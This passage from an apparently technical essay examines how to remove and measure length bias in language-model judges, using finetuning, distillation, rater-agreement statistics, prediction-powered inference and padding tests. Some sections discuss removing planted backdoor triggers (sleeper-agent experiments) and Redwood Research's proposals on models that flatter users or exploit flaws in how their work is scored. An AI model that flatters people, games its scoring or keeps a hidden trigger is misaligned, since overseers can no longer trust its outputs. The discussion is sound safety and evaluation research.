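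In the fifteen-behaviour experiment, adding the student's answers afterwards worked best. The two results are consistent if later training tends to weaken whatever an earlier, narrow round of finetuning put in. That helps when the earlier round planted a behaviour the developer wants to remove, as in this experiment, but hurts when it made an improvement the developer wants to keep. Removing a naturally learned length bias is more like the second case, because the bias is older and the correction is the recent, narrow change. Mixing in the student's own answers from the start is therefore probably better.

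### Forecasts with a computable right answer

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) set out to remove a bias that nobody had planted in the model. Qwen3-32B overreacts to recent numbers when it forecasts a series, as people do. The researchers generated series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20. The best forecast is then ρ times the latest value for the next step, and ρ² times the latest value for the step after. When ρ is zero, past values don't help predict later ones, so the best forecast is always zero.

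To measure overreaction, they compared the forecast made two steps ahead with the revised forecast made one step ahead, and estimated b in

actual value − revised forecast = a + b × (revised forecast − earlier forecast)

A negative b means that upward revisions tend to go too far. Before finetuning, b ranged from −0.456 at ρ = 0 to −0.260 at ρ = 1. Telling the model to act as a rational investor changed almost nothing. A paragraph warning it about this exact bias moved b to −0.150 at ρ = 1, but only to −0.438 at ρ = 0. Gao and colleagues then finetuned the model with LoRA on about 30,000 examples of the best forecast. On new series, the finetuned model's b ranged from −0.073 to −0.003 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

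The coefficient overstates how complete the correction was. The next table compares the standard deviation of the model's forecasts, which Gao and colleagues report, with that of ideal forecasts, calculated from the formula for the series.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead: ideal | 0 | 8.7 | 26.7 |
| Before finetuning | 18.9 | 21.3 | 34.5 |
| After finetuning | 4.0 | 9.5 | 25.9 |
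| Two steps ahead: ideal | 0 | 3.5 | 21.3 |
| Before finetuning | 21.2 | 23.0 | 35.2 |
| After finetuning | 12.1 | 12.2 | 26.5 |

The spread of the next-step forecasts came close to the ideal. The two-step-ahead forecasts remained far too variable at low ρ, and at ρ = 0 they averaged 6.0 when they should have averaged zero.

These poor two-step forecasts also affect b, because they are used to calculate the revision. At ρ = 0, if the remaining errors at the two horizons were unrelated, b would be about −4.0²/(4.0² + 12.1²), or −0.10, which is close to the reported −0.073. If the two-step forecasts had been perfect, the same one-step forecasts would have given a b of −1. The coefficient can therefore be near zero even when both forecasts still have errors. The one-step rows of the table are better evidence that the finetuning worked.

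In a second experiment, the model forecast monthly returns for S&P 500 companies from their previous twelve monthly returns. Nobody can compute the best forecast here, so Gao and colleagues trained the model on the returns that actually followed. These are nearly ideal weak labels because, although they are very noisy, there is little reason for their errors to be biased towards stocks that had recently done well. Returns in the test data had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points around an average of 1.1%, so any single return is a very poor guide to what a forecaster should have expected. Before finetuning, an extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast by 0.39 points. Afterwards it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points, which the researchers attribute to a weak tendency of stock returns to reverse.

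Finetuning also introduced an error that the bias measure couldn't detect. The average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which was correct, to 2.9%. The regression behind the bias measure fits a separate average for each company and each month, so a shift that affects all forecasts doesn't change the measure.

It is unknown whether finetuning with LoRA reduced the model's general capability, because both of Gao and colleagues' evaluations concern forecasting. They expect the model's other abilities to stay intact because the original parameters are frozen, but the added parameters act on every input. The method doesn't always succeed, either. *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026) also used LoRA to finetune language models towards a rational rule for updating expectations. The weights that the models gave to different pieces of information shifted but still didn't add up as the rule requires.

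### Comparison with unrelated training

Planted behaviours often fade when a model is finetuned on unrelated data, so a drop in the bias after finetuning on a teacher's labels doesn't show that the labels caused it. Suppose a planted length bias falls from 24 points to 6 after finetuning on the teacher's labels, but also falls to 10 in an identical copy of the student finetuned for as long on unrelated data. The teacher's labels then account for only 4 points of the 18-point reduction, and finetuning of any kind accounts for the other 14.

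The unrelated training should match the real one in number of examples, number of steps and step size, since each affects how much a model forgets. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* illustrates two kinds of data a researcher could use. Qwen answers the Alpaca prompts normally in one and like a pirate in the other. Neither concerns the planted behaviour, but the pirate answers push the student much further from its usual way of writing. Using both would help separate the effect of continued training from that of a large change in style.

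By this standard, Zhao and colleagues have good evidence that their method removed two of the three triggers in the film-review task, because students trained on correct labels alone kept those two. The fifteen-behaviour experiment is harder to interpret. Llama's answers to general requests contained no information about the planted behaviours, so the main treatment was also unrelated training. The experiment shows that such training can remove planted behaviours, but it can't show that using a teacher without them made any difference.

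Gao and colleagues compared finetuning only with changes to the prompt. Forgetting is still unlikely to explain their result, because the one-step forecasts moved towards a different ideal for each value of ρ. A similar argument applies to the eyebag results, where the bias changed with the make-up of the finetuning set while the set's size stayed the same.

### Planted and naturally learned biases

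*Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, raises the possibility that planted behaviours are "shallow", and so easier to remove than those a model learns in normal training. It notes that ordinary training has sometimes made small models forget a planted behaviour, but that larger models have been studied too little to support a confident conclusion.

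Removing a preference for length will probably differ from removing a planted trigger. Zhao and colleagues planted each trigger with 1,000 examples, whereas a preference for length can come from a large part of the human feedback used in training, and from pretraining. The preference is also connected to useful knowledge. Removing a trigger phrase takes nothing of value from a film-review classifier, but a judge that stops rewarding length might also stop noticing when a short answer leaves something out.

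In one respect, though, a natural length bias should be easier to correct. Every finetuning pair of unequal length exercises it, so s is large. If a trigger never appears in the finetuning data, s is zero and the linear model predicts that the planted behaviour will survive in full. Many planted behaviours don't survive, so their removal must depend on changes that spread from one kind of input to another. An experiment with triggers therefore tests a different mechanism from the one that would correct a judge's length bias, and success with one is weak evidence about the other.

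The forecasting experiment is the most informative of the four about natural biases. It removed most of the overreaction in one-step-ahead forecasts, but it used tens of thousands of ideal answers for a narrow numerical task.

Redwood Research proposes testing this more directly by taking a model that already flatters its users, or that exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and training it against k examples of the behaviour. Researchers would confirm that the behaviour had stopped on those examples, then measure how often it still occurred in new situations. Repeating this for different values of k would show how many examples are needed to correct the behaviour generally. Running the same procedure on harmless habits would show whether the unwanted behaviour is unusually hard to remove. To test length bias this way, researchers could finetune an existing judge on k of the teacher's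 labels for mathematics, then measure its bias on code or essays.

### Starting again with a fresh model

A developer could also leave the biased student as it is and pass its knowledge to another model. In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, the strong model produces many answers, and a weaker or untrained model that lacks the unwanted tendency learns to imitate them. The natural choice for the imitating model is the version of the strong model from before reinforcement learning. Transferring what the strong model learned in reinforcement learning back into that version takes much less compute than the original training. Redwood Research is less sure about pretraining, and leaves open whether distillation could reproduce a model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the compute.

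The main advantage is that the developer controls the data. Training the strong model required whatever data made it capable, including data that taught the bias. Once the model exists, it can answer any questions, so the developer can choose questions where the bias doesn't appear and discard any answers that show it.

In the length example, this reverses the earlier advice against pairs matched for length. Training on such pairs leaves the length weight unchanged, which is what the developer wants for a fresh model whose length weight starts at zero. The fresh model could learn to judge from the student's choices on matched pairs, where length has no influence, and so acquire the student's weight on evidence without its weight on length. This works only if the fresh model starts with no length bias and its judgment carries over from pairs of equal length to pairs of unequal length.

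Redwood Research describes several ways distillation could fail. Some biased answers may be too subtle for the developer to find and discard. Even flawless answers might contain enough information about the strong model for training to rebuild the same internal structure, including the bias. Subliminal learning makes this a particular concern when the fresh model is an earlier version of the strong one, because the two share a base model. The bias may also come from something the new training repeats, in which case choosing answers carefully won't prevent it. Redwood Research rates such techniques as only mildly to moderately promising and considers their low cost the main attraction.

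### Knowing what to measure

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the bias and could measure it directly. Wang and Russakovsky had gender labels for their photographs, and used them both to build the finetuning sets and to score the results. Gao and colleagues had a formula for the ideal forecast. Zhao and colleagues trained without the trigger, but needed it to check whether the training had worked.

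The fifteen-behaviour experiment shows how knowing the triggers can also improve the result. Its trade-off curves used the best saved versions of each student, and identifying those versions required the triggers. In some runs outside the reported comparison, a planted behaviour fell to zero and then returned with further training, so successful removal could depend on when training stopped. The researchers think their main differences are too large to be explained by the choice of version. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger has to choose a version without seeing its removal score, and could choose one in which the behaviour has returned.

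## Estimating the remaining bias from unlabelled answers

A developer with no trusted labels can run the student on any number of pairs and count its choices, but can't tell from those choices alone how much length bias remains. Estimating the bias also requires some outside fact or assumption, and methods that work without an answer key differ mainly in which one they use.

### Two worlds with the same choices

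Suppose the student compares 10,000 pairs of solutions and picks the longer one in 6,200. If it judges every pair correctly, the longer solution is better in exactly those 6,200 pairs, and the student has no length bias. But the student could also be the biased judge of the running example, with the longer solution better in only 5,000 pairs. It would then pick the longer solution in 4,800 of those pairs and in 1,400 of the other 5,000, and its bias would be 24 points.

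The student's choices and stated probabilities can be identical on every pair in both worlds, with only the answer key differing. A procedure that uses only the student's output must therefore return the same estimate in both, so if it is right in one world, it is wrong by 24 points in the other. Adding pairs doesn't help, because the same construction works for any number of them. Someone could tell the worlds apart by checking which solutions are correct, but that would amount to producing trusted labels.

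Even the student's overall accuracy would not be enough to determine its length bias. A student that is right 84% of the time, whether the longer or the shorter solution is better, has no length bias. But if the longer solution is better in 67.6% of pairs, this student picks the longer one 62% of the time, so it matches the biased student on both that rate and overall accuracy. The developer also needs to know how often the longer solution is better. If the developer knew this to be half the time, the length bias would be 2 × (0.62 − 0.50), or 24 percentage points.

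Asking more judges doesn't remove the difficulty. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a similar result for a panel of language models that score responses. In their model each response has a quality q and a nuisance attribute c, such as length, and the two are independent normal variables with variance 1. The judges' scores are

x = uq + vc

where the vectors u and v list how strongly each judge responds to quality and to the nuisance. They are perpendicular and have length 1. Rotating u and v together leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged. With two judges, for example, one might score pure quality and the other pure length, or the reverse, or their scores might be 0.8q − 0.6c and 0.6q + 0.8c. The two scores are uncorrelated in every case, so even an unlimited supply of them would not show which judge to trust.

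The developer can measure length and see which scores rise with it. But longer solutions may be better, so a score that rises with length may still be a good one. Shin and Sala address this by comparing scores before and after edits meant to change only the nuisance.

### What a teacher's choices add

A weak teacher can supply the missing fact if its mistakes have nothing to do with length. Let π be the share of pairs in which the longer solution is better, and let a be the teacher's accuracy. By the flip-rate formula, its rate of longer picks is

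t = aπ + (1 − a)(1 − π)

Solving for the true rate gives

π = (t − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

Epidemiologists use this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats the language model judge as the imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers judges whose error rates differ between right and wrong answers, and estimates both rates from a human-labelled calibration set.

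With a = 0.7 and t = 0.50, the formula gives π = 0.50. Over 10,000 pairs, the standard error of t is 0.005, so the standard error of π is 0.005 / 0.4 = 0.0125. The student's 62% is more than nine standard errors above 0.50.

When π isn't one half, a comparison of the student's rate with π can mislead. The unbiased student that is right 84% of the time picks the longer solution in 62% of pairs when it should do so in 67.6%, because its random mistakes pull the rate towards one half. The developer therefore also needs the student's overall accuracy, A. If the student's mistakes are independent of the teacher's, A comes from the same formula, with the rate at which the two agree in place of t. In the example they agree on 63.6% of pairs, which gives (0.636 − 0.3)/0.4, or 84%. With u for the student's rate of longer picks, its two accuracies are

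longer solution better: (A + u − 1 + π) / 2π

shorter solution better: (A − u + 1 − π) / 2(1 − π)

These come to 96% and 72%, as they should. The estimated bias of 24 points has a standard error of about 1.7 points with 10,000 pairs, so a bias that finetuning had reduced to 3 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 30,000 pairs, which is practical because they don't need labels.

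The assumption about the teacher is much harder to satisfy. Suppose the teacher's accuracy is a + δ when the longer solution is better and a − δ when the shorter one is. Its rate of longer picks then rises by δ whatever π is, and the estimate of π rises by δ/(2a − 1). For a 70% teacher with a δ of 5 points, the estimate rises by 12.5 points. If π is really 50%, the developer would estimate it at 62.5%, and the student's 62% rate of longer picks would look about right. On the same data, the two accuracy formulas would give the student a bias of about 6 points instead of 24.

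To keep the error in π below 2.5 points, the developer needs to know that the lean is under one point. Confirming this with a margin of two standard errors takes about 8,400 trusted labels, and a developer with that many could measure the student's bias directly. The same lean causes a larger error when the teacher's accuracy is closer to chance. At 55% accuracy, a lean of 5 points would move the estimate by 50 points.

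An error in a matters less, because a only affects how far the estimate is from one half, as the equivalent formula ½ + (t − ½)/(2a − 1) shows. When t is 0.50, the estimate is 0.50 for any teacher that beats chance. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a value of a measured on one model's answers may be wrong for another's. A developer can avoid this problem by testing the student on the same fixed pairs before and after finetuning, because the teacher's labels stay the same. If the student writes the answers and the teacher grades them, finetuning changes the answers, and the teacher's error rates may change too.

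### Accuracy from three raters

The developer can't measure a directly without trusted labels, but can infer it from how often three raters agree, provided their errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

g₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Writing m for 2a − 1, this becomes 2g₁₂ − 1 = m₁m₂. Suppose the three pairs of raters agree on 62%, 66% and 74% of the examples. The products are then

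m₁m₂ = 0.24, m₁m₃ = 0.32, m₂m₃ = 0.48

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives m₁² = 0.16, so m₁ is 0.4. Then m₂ is 0.6 and m₃ is 0.8, so the accuracies are 70%, 80% and 90%.

The square root could also be −0.4, which would give accuracies of 30%, 20% and 10%. This mirror-image solution fits the data equally well, so the developer must assume that the raters are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits a model of this kind to language-model judges, chooses between the two solutions by agreement with the majority vote.

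This calculation assumes that each rater is equally accurate whether the longer or the shorter solution is better, which isn't true of raters with length biases. If the classes are balanced (the longer solution is better in half of the pairs), the developer can still recover each rater's average accuracy by using the covariances of the raters' votes instead of their agreement rates. But a developer who knew that the classes were balanced could already work out the student's bias from its 62% rate alone.

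If π is unknown and any rater may be biased, the developer has to use the full pattern of choices. Three raters can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, π and two accuracies for each rater, but the evidence for estimating them is weak. The table shows two worlds in which each rater picks the longer solution as often in one as in the other, and each pair of raters agrees as often.

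| | Biased student | Nearly unbiased student |
|---|---|---|
| Longer solution is better | 50% | 68% |
| Student's accuracy when the longer / shorter is better | 96% / 72% | 85% / 88% |
| Teacher's accuracy | 70% / 70% | 64% / 79% |
| Third rater's accuracy | 80% / 80% | 71% / 94% |
| All three pick the longer solution | 27.7% | 26.1% |

The worlds differ only in three-way patterns such as the last row. With 10,000 pairs, the difference is much larger than sampling error, but a small amount of shared error among the raters could also produce it.

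Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave the standard method for fitting such models, which they developed for errors in patients' records. It starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, and repeats the two steps until they settle. Suppose the current estimates are 70%, 80% and 90%, and the two answers are equally common. If the 70% and 80% raters pick the longer solution and the 90% rater picks the shorter one, the odds in favour of the longer are

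(0.7/0.3) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.04

so two votes barely outweigh one. The approach can work well with people. In an example from the tutorial *Aggregating MA*, it recovered about 93% of the right labels from annotators' votes, three points more than a majority vote. It also put the shares of the two classes at 48% and 52%, when both were really 50%.

Two raters are enough if the developer has two sets of pairs in which the longer solution is better at different rates. Hui and Walter (1980) proved this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. Each group of patients provides three independent numbers, six in total. There are also six unknowns, two error rates for each test and one disease rate for each group. The tests' errors must be independent, and each test must have the same error rates in both groups. A developer could therefore use just the student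 and the teacher, with one set of pairs in which longer solutions are usually better and another in which they aren't. However, the student's bias would have to be equally strong in both sets.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture found 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is encouraging, though it covers only missed cases, not false alarms. It is also a little surprising, because Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, whereas these were both skin tests.

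### Mistakes that the raters share

Shared mistakes make raters agree more often, and the method attributes this to accuracy. Suppose three raters are each right in 70% of pairs. In 20% of the pairs all three make the same mistake, and in the rest they err independently and are right 87.5% of the time. Their agreement rate is

0.2 + 0.8 × (0.875² + 0.125²) = 0.825

Independent raters with 70% accuracy would agree on only 58% of pairs. From 82.5%, the method infers an accuracy of 90%.

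If the shared mistake is to prefer a longer but worse solution, the estimate of π is wrong too. Suppose the longer solution is really better in half of the pairs. Each of these raters then picks the longer one in 67.5% of pairs, and the correction gives an estimated true rate of 72%. If that estimate were right, an unbiased judge with the student's accuracy would pick the longer solution in 65% of pairs. The student picks it in 62%, so it would seem to lean slightly towards short solutions.

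Raters can also make correlated mistakes without sharing a bias. If some pairs are harder than others, raters tend to be right together on the easy pairs and wrong together on the hard ones. *Aggregating MA* points out that this alone violates the independence assumption.

### Evaluating language models without an answer key

Language models make many of the same mistakes, and this limits what a panel of them can show. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared them with the majority of 100 human annotators. With an average correlation of 0.391 between the judges' errors, the effective number of independent votes is

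9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas those of nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. About half of the confusions on those items came from choosing "contradiction" too often, which looks more like a shared bias than chance. The Dawid–Skene method and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes by the human majority, since people disagreed on many of the items, but Kohli found that this disagreement explained little of the gap.

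Several recent methods still rely on the judges being independent. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) ranks models from pairwise comparisons, estimates how well each judge tells good models from bad ones, and gives less weight to judges that do this poorly. It leaves shared biases to future work. If most judges favour longer answers, a judge without that bias could appear to be a poor one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also estimates judges' reliability without reference answers, and cautions that better agreement doesn't mean shared biases have gone. The entropy of the votes, a common measure of a panel's uncertainty, also misses shared errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* notes that it is zero for any unanimous panel, right or wrong.

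Other methods model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) includes direct links between judges, so that agreement between two similar models counts for less. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume instead that hidden factors drive the scores, one of them quality and the others confounders such as wordiness. The method uses correlations between judges to separate the factors, then by default treats the one behind the strongest shared variation as quality.

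That default would be wrong for a panel whose strongest shared tendency is to reward length, because the method would treat length as quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the default can fail and suggest using a small set of human-rated examples instead. CARE still improved on existing methods across 12 datasets, reducing error by up to 26.8%, so quality may often be the strongest factor. VoirDire, which learns from edited responses, did better than CARE on 11 of the 12 datasets in Shin and Sala's comparison. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.6%. Shin and Sala made the edited pairs without correct labels, but they used a validation set to choose the kinds of edit and tune the method.

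A single judge can also do badly without reference answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about a type of solar cell. It compared their verdicts with computed reference answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Without access to the reference answers, Claude Opus had a kappa of 0.557 and rejected 30.7% of correct answers. Qwen3-14B had a kappa of 0.087 and accepted 45.7% of wrong answers, and its estimate of the tested systems' accuracy was more than twice the true figure.

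### Checking a student with its own teacher

If a developer has finetuned the student on a teacher's labels, using the same teacher to check the result is circular in two ways.

The student may have copied some of the teacher's mistakes, in which case their errors are no longer independent. Suppose that after finetuning the student copies the teacher's label in a random 10% of pairs and otherwise behaves as before. Its accuracy falls from 84% to 82.6%, but its agreement with the teacher rises from 63.6% to 67.2%, so the formula gives an accuracy of 93%. If the student copied the teacher in 20% of pairs, the formula would give 102%. A developer would notice that 102% is impossible, but might not notice the error when moderate copying produces a believable number.

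The estimate of π doesn't have this problem, because it comes only from the teacher's choices, which finetuning the student doesn't change. However, both the estimate and the training assume that the teacher's mistakes are unrelated to length. If that assumption is false, training can leave the student with the teacher's preference for length, and the check will miss this bias because it counts the same preference as evidence that longer solutions are better.

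A different judge helps only if it also makes different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues used each model's answers as the key for marking the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. They underrated models more accurate than themselves. A weak teacher would therefore underrate a strong student, and in the length example it would give the student a score of 63.6% instead of 84%. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against correct answers.

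### Combining a few trusted labels with many predictions

A modest number of trusted labels can replace most of these assumptions. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a model's predictions on a large unlabelled set and corrects them with a small labelled one. Let Y be 1 if the longer solution is better and 0 if it isn't, and let f be 1 if a model picks the longer one. The estimate of π is

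(average of f over N unlabelled pairs) + (average of Y − f over n labelled pairs)

If the student picks the longer solution 12 points too often, the second average will be about −0.12, and the correction cancels the bias. The method doesn't assume that the model's errors are random or independent of anything. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

With a large unlabelled set, most of the uncertainty comes from the second term, which is small if the model is usually right. A poor model can make the estimate worse than having no predictions. For the 70% teacher, Var(Y − f) is 0.30, while the variance of Y alone is only 0.25. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ. At λ = 0 the method ignores the predictions, and the best value is

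λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

For the 70% teacher, with 400 trusted labels and 10,000 unlabelled pairs, λ is 0.38. The standard error of π is then 2.3 points, compared with 2.5 from the trusted labels alone.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a formula for how many trusted labels a study needs. When N is much larger than n, predictions with a squared correlation ρ² with the right answers cut this number by a fraction of about ρ². No estimator can do better in large samples without further assumptions. The table applies the exact formula to a test of whether π is 50% or 5 points away from it, with 10,000 unlabelled pairs, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

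| Source of predictions | ρ² | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 785 |
| Weak teacher | 0.16 | 668 |
| Biased student | 0.49 | 416 |

The biased student is more useful than the unbiased teacher because it makes fewer mistakes overall and the trusted labels correct any systematic error.

The developer ultimately wants to know the student's bias, not π. Suppose the student is now right in about 84% of both kinds of pair. With trusted labels alone, the developer would need about 1,690 of them to detect a remaining length bias of 5 points with the same reliability. Using the student's choices on the 10,000 unlabelled pairs as well reduces this to about 860. The labelled pairs show how often the student is right when it picks the longer solution and when it picks the shorter one, and the unlabelled pairs show how often it makes each choice. The developer can calculate the student's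 two accuracies from these rates.

Agreement with the weak teacher is a poor predictor of whether the student is right, with a ρ² of only 0.09, so it adds little to a check on the student. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues showing that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's errors can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

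A model's own comparisons can also make an estimate of its accuracy more precise. Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, had models answer 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and choose between two answers that another model had written. These choices help predict whether the model will get a question right, so they can be used to reduce the random error from using a small sample. The adjusted estimate was closer than the raw one to the accuracy on the full set for all ten models, and the average error fell from 5.2 points to 2.3. Zhang still needed the correct answers to all 50 questions.

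### Trusted labels only for easy questions

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues make this assumption, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation use a fixed scheme to choose what to label, independent of the preferences already observed. A developer breaks the assumption by labelling only the easier solutions, which are often the only ones people can verify.

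Suppose half of the 10,000 pairs are easy and half are hard, and the longer solution is better in half of each group. On easy pairs, the student is right 96% of the time when the longer solution is better and 92% when the shorter one is. On hard pairs, the figures are 96% and 52%. Its average accuracies are still 96% and 72%, but nearly all of its bias is on the hard pairs.

If all 400 trusted labels come from easy pairs, they show that the student picks the longer solution only two percentage points too often. The method subtracts those two points from the overall 62% and estimates that the longer solution is better in 60% of pairs. The standard error is 1.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%, well above the true value of 50%. More labels from easy pairs would narrow the interval around the wrong value. Measuring the student's length bias directly on the labelled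 pairs would give 4 points instead of 24.

This pattern is plausible for a real judge, because the evidence on an easy pair is strong enough to outweigh a preference for length, while on a hard pair it often isn't. For the same reason, a teacher's accuracy measured on easy pairs will usually be too high, which makes the correction for its errors inaccurate too. Estimating a judge's error rates separately for easy and hard pairs doesn't solve this, because without trusted labels on the hard pairs the developer still has to assume something about the judge's error rate on them.

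Reweighting the labelled pairs can correct for having too few hard ones, but only if at least some hard pairs were verified. A developer could instead measure the bias at several levels of difficulty and extrapolate, but this assumes that the trend continues where nobody can check the answers. Paying for a few hard labels is usually better, even if they cost many times as much as easy ones. By verifying fifty randomly chosen hard pairs, whatever the cost, the developer would find that the student picks the longer solution about 22 points too often, with a standard error of 6.5 points. The sample must be drawn from all the hard pairs, because those that are quick to verify are likely to be the easiest.

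## Behavioural tests that need no answer key

A developer who can't tell which of two solutions is better can still lengthen one and see whether the student's choice changes. The original and lengthened versions form a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. If the student's choices change with the feature, the student is biased, whichever solution is better.

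### Padding a solution

To test for length bias, the developer takes pairs of solutions of about equal length, pads one solution in each pair with text that adds no content, such as a restatement of the problem, and records which solution the student picks. The developer then pads only the other solution, keeping the order the same, and records the choice again. A student that judges only the content picks the same solution both times, while one that follows length picks whichever solution is padded.

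Let n be the number of pairs, n₊ the number in which the choice follows the padding, and n₋ the number in which it goes against the padding. The estimated length bias is

b = (n₊ − n₋) / n

with a standard error of

√[(n₊ + n₋)/n − b²] / √n

Suppose the student follows the padding in 270 of 1,000 pairs and goes against it in 30. Its bias is then 24 points, with a standard error of 1.6. If finetuning lowers the first count to 60 and leaves the second at 30, the bias is 3 points with a standard error of 0.9, so the test can still detect it. The earlier estimate from a weak teacher's choices had a standard error of 1.7 points even with 10,000 pairs.

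The share of changed answers alone would be misleading. It is 30% in the first case, but a student that samples its answers will sometimes give a different one even when the input is the same. These changes go in both directions equally often, so they cancel in b.

If padding never changes which solution is better, b equals the accuracy gap used so far to define length bias. Each solution is the longer one exactly once, so the longer solution is better in half of the comparisons, whereas this share is unknown for natural pairs.

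The size of b also depends on how close the pairs are, because length decides only close calls. If the evidence of the linear student from the earlier example follows a normal distribution, the student would follow the padding in 38% of pairs before finetuning, in 8% after training on pairs that all differ in length, and in 64% after training on a set in which only 2% of pairs differ in length. A test set with more close calls would give higher figures for the same student, so the developer should use the same pairs before and after finetuning.

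### When the edit changes more than length

Padding may make a solution worse, because a reader has to search through it for the argument and a careless restatement can introduce an error. If padding turns the better solution into the worse one in 5% of pairs, a flawless judge decides against the padded solution in those pairs and scores −5 points. A judge that scores zero would then favour length by about 5 points. The problem is smaller when the question is which solution is correct, since repeating a true statement doesn't make a proof wrong, and larger when the question is which is better written.

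If a language model writes the padding, it may also change the solution's style. As a control, the developer can have the same model rewrite the solution without lengthening it. Any effect of this rewrite comes from style, so the developer can subtract it from the effect of the padded version.

Padding a solution without changing its content tests for only one kind of length bias. A reward model that penalises padding, as some recent ones do, might still favour solutions with more steps. Adding real steps would test this, but it would also change the content, so the developer would again need to know which solution is better.

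This problem is harder in tests of political even-handedness. A developer can ask a model to argue for a policy and then against it, and compare the two responses for length, care and willingness. But one side may have stronger evidence, so a fair model need not write equally persuasive essays. Refusals are easier to compare, because writing one essay and declining the other looks uneven whatever the evidence for each side. Comparing quality requires a grader, which may have political leanings of its own.

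### Questions that the context leaves open

A developer can also write questions that nobody could answer from the information given. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, two people share an office, one who jogs after work and one who uses a wheelchair, and the model has to say who is productive. The text supports neither answer, so a model that consistently favours one group across many such items is biased.

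*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) used these items to compare eight ways of reducing bias in seven language models. The score is the share of responses that either go against the stereotype or decline to choose. The table gives some of the results.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 52.4% | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| Prompt to reason step by step and avoid bias | 82.8% | 87.2% | 92.5% |
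| Finetuning on anti-stereotypical responses | 52.1% | 44.4% | not tested |
| Training to prefer those responses to stereotypical ones | 58.6% | 43.4% | not tested |

Finetuning on anti-stereotypical responses had almost no effect, while the prompt had a large one. However, the score is a poor measure of lean, because a model that chose between the two people at random would score 50%, about the same as the untreated models.

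*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) uses a score that separates these cases. It doubles the share of stereotypical answers among the responses that choose someone, subtracts one, and multiplies the result by the share of all responses that choose someone. Suppose one model gives 40 stereotypical answers, 40 anti-stereotypical answers and 20 refusals, and another gives 40 stereotypical answers and 60 refusals. Both score 60% on BiasFreeBench, but on this measure the first scores 0 and the second scores 40, on a scale that runs to 100.

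Refusals can hide a bias as well as reduce it. Across 30 models, Jeong and colleagues found that instruction tuning mainly made models abstain more and changed their internal representations little. Some small models became less fair when they were required to choose an answer. A judge that is allowed to declare ties could likewise stop showing its preference for longer answers without losing it, so the developer should also test it without allowing ties.

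### Contradictions between answers

Sometimes the developer knows how two right answers must be related without knowing either answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this into a general method. Each rule states that if some inputs are related by P, their right answers must be related by Q. When a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong. In the padding test, P is "same content" and Q is "same verdict".

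To test bail decisions, they created ten versions of each of 1,560 suspects, making the criminal record better or worse and changing nothing else. In 78 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

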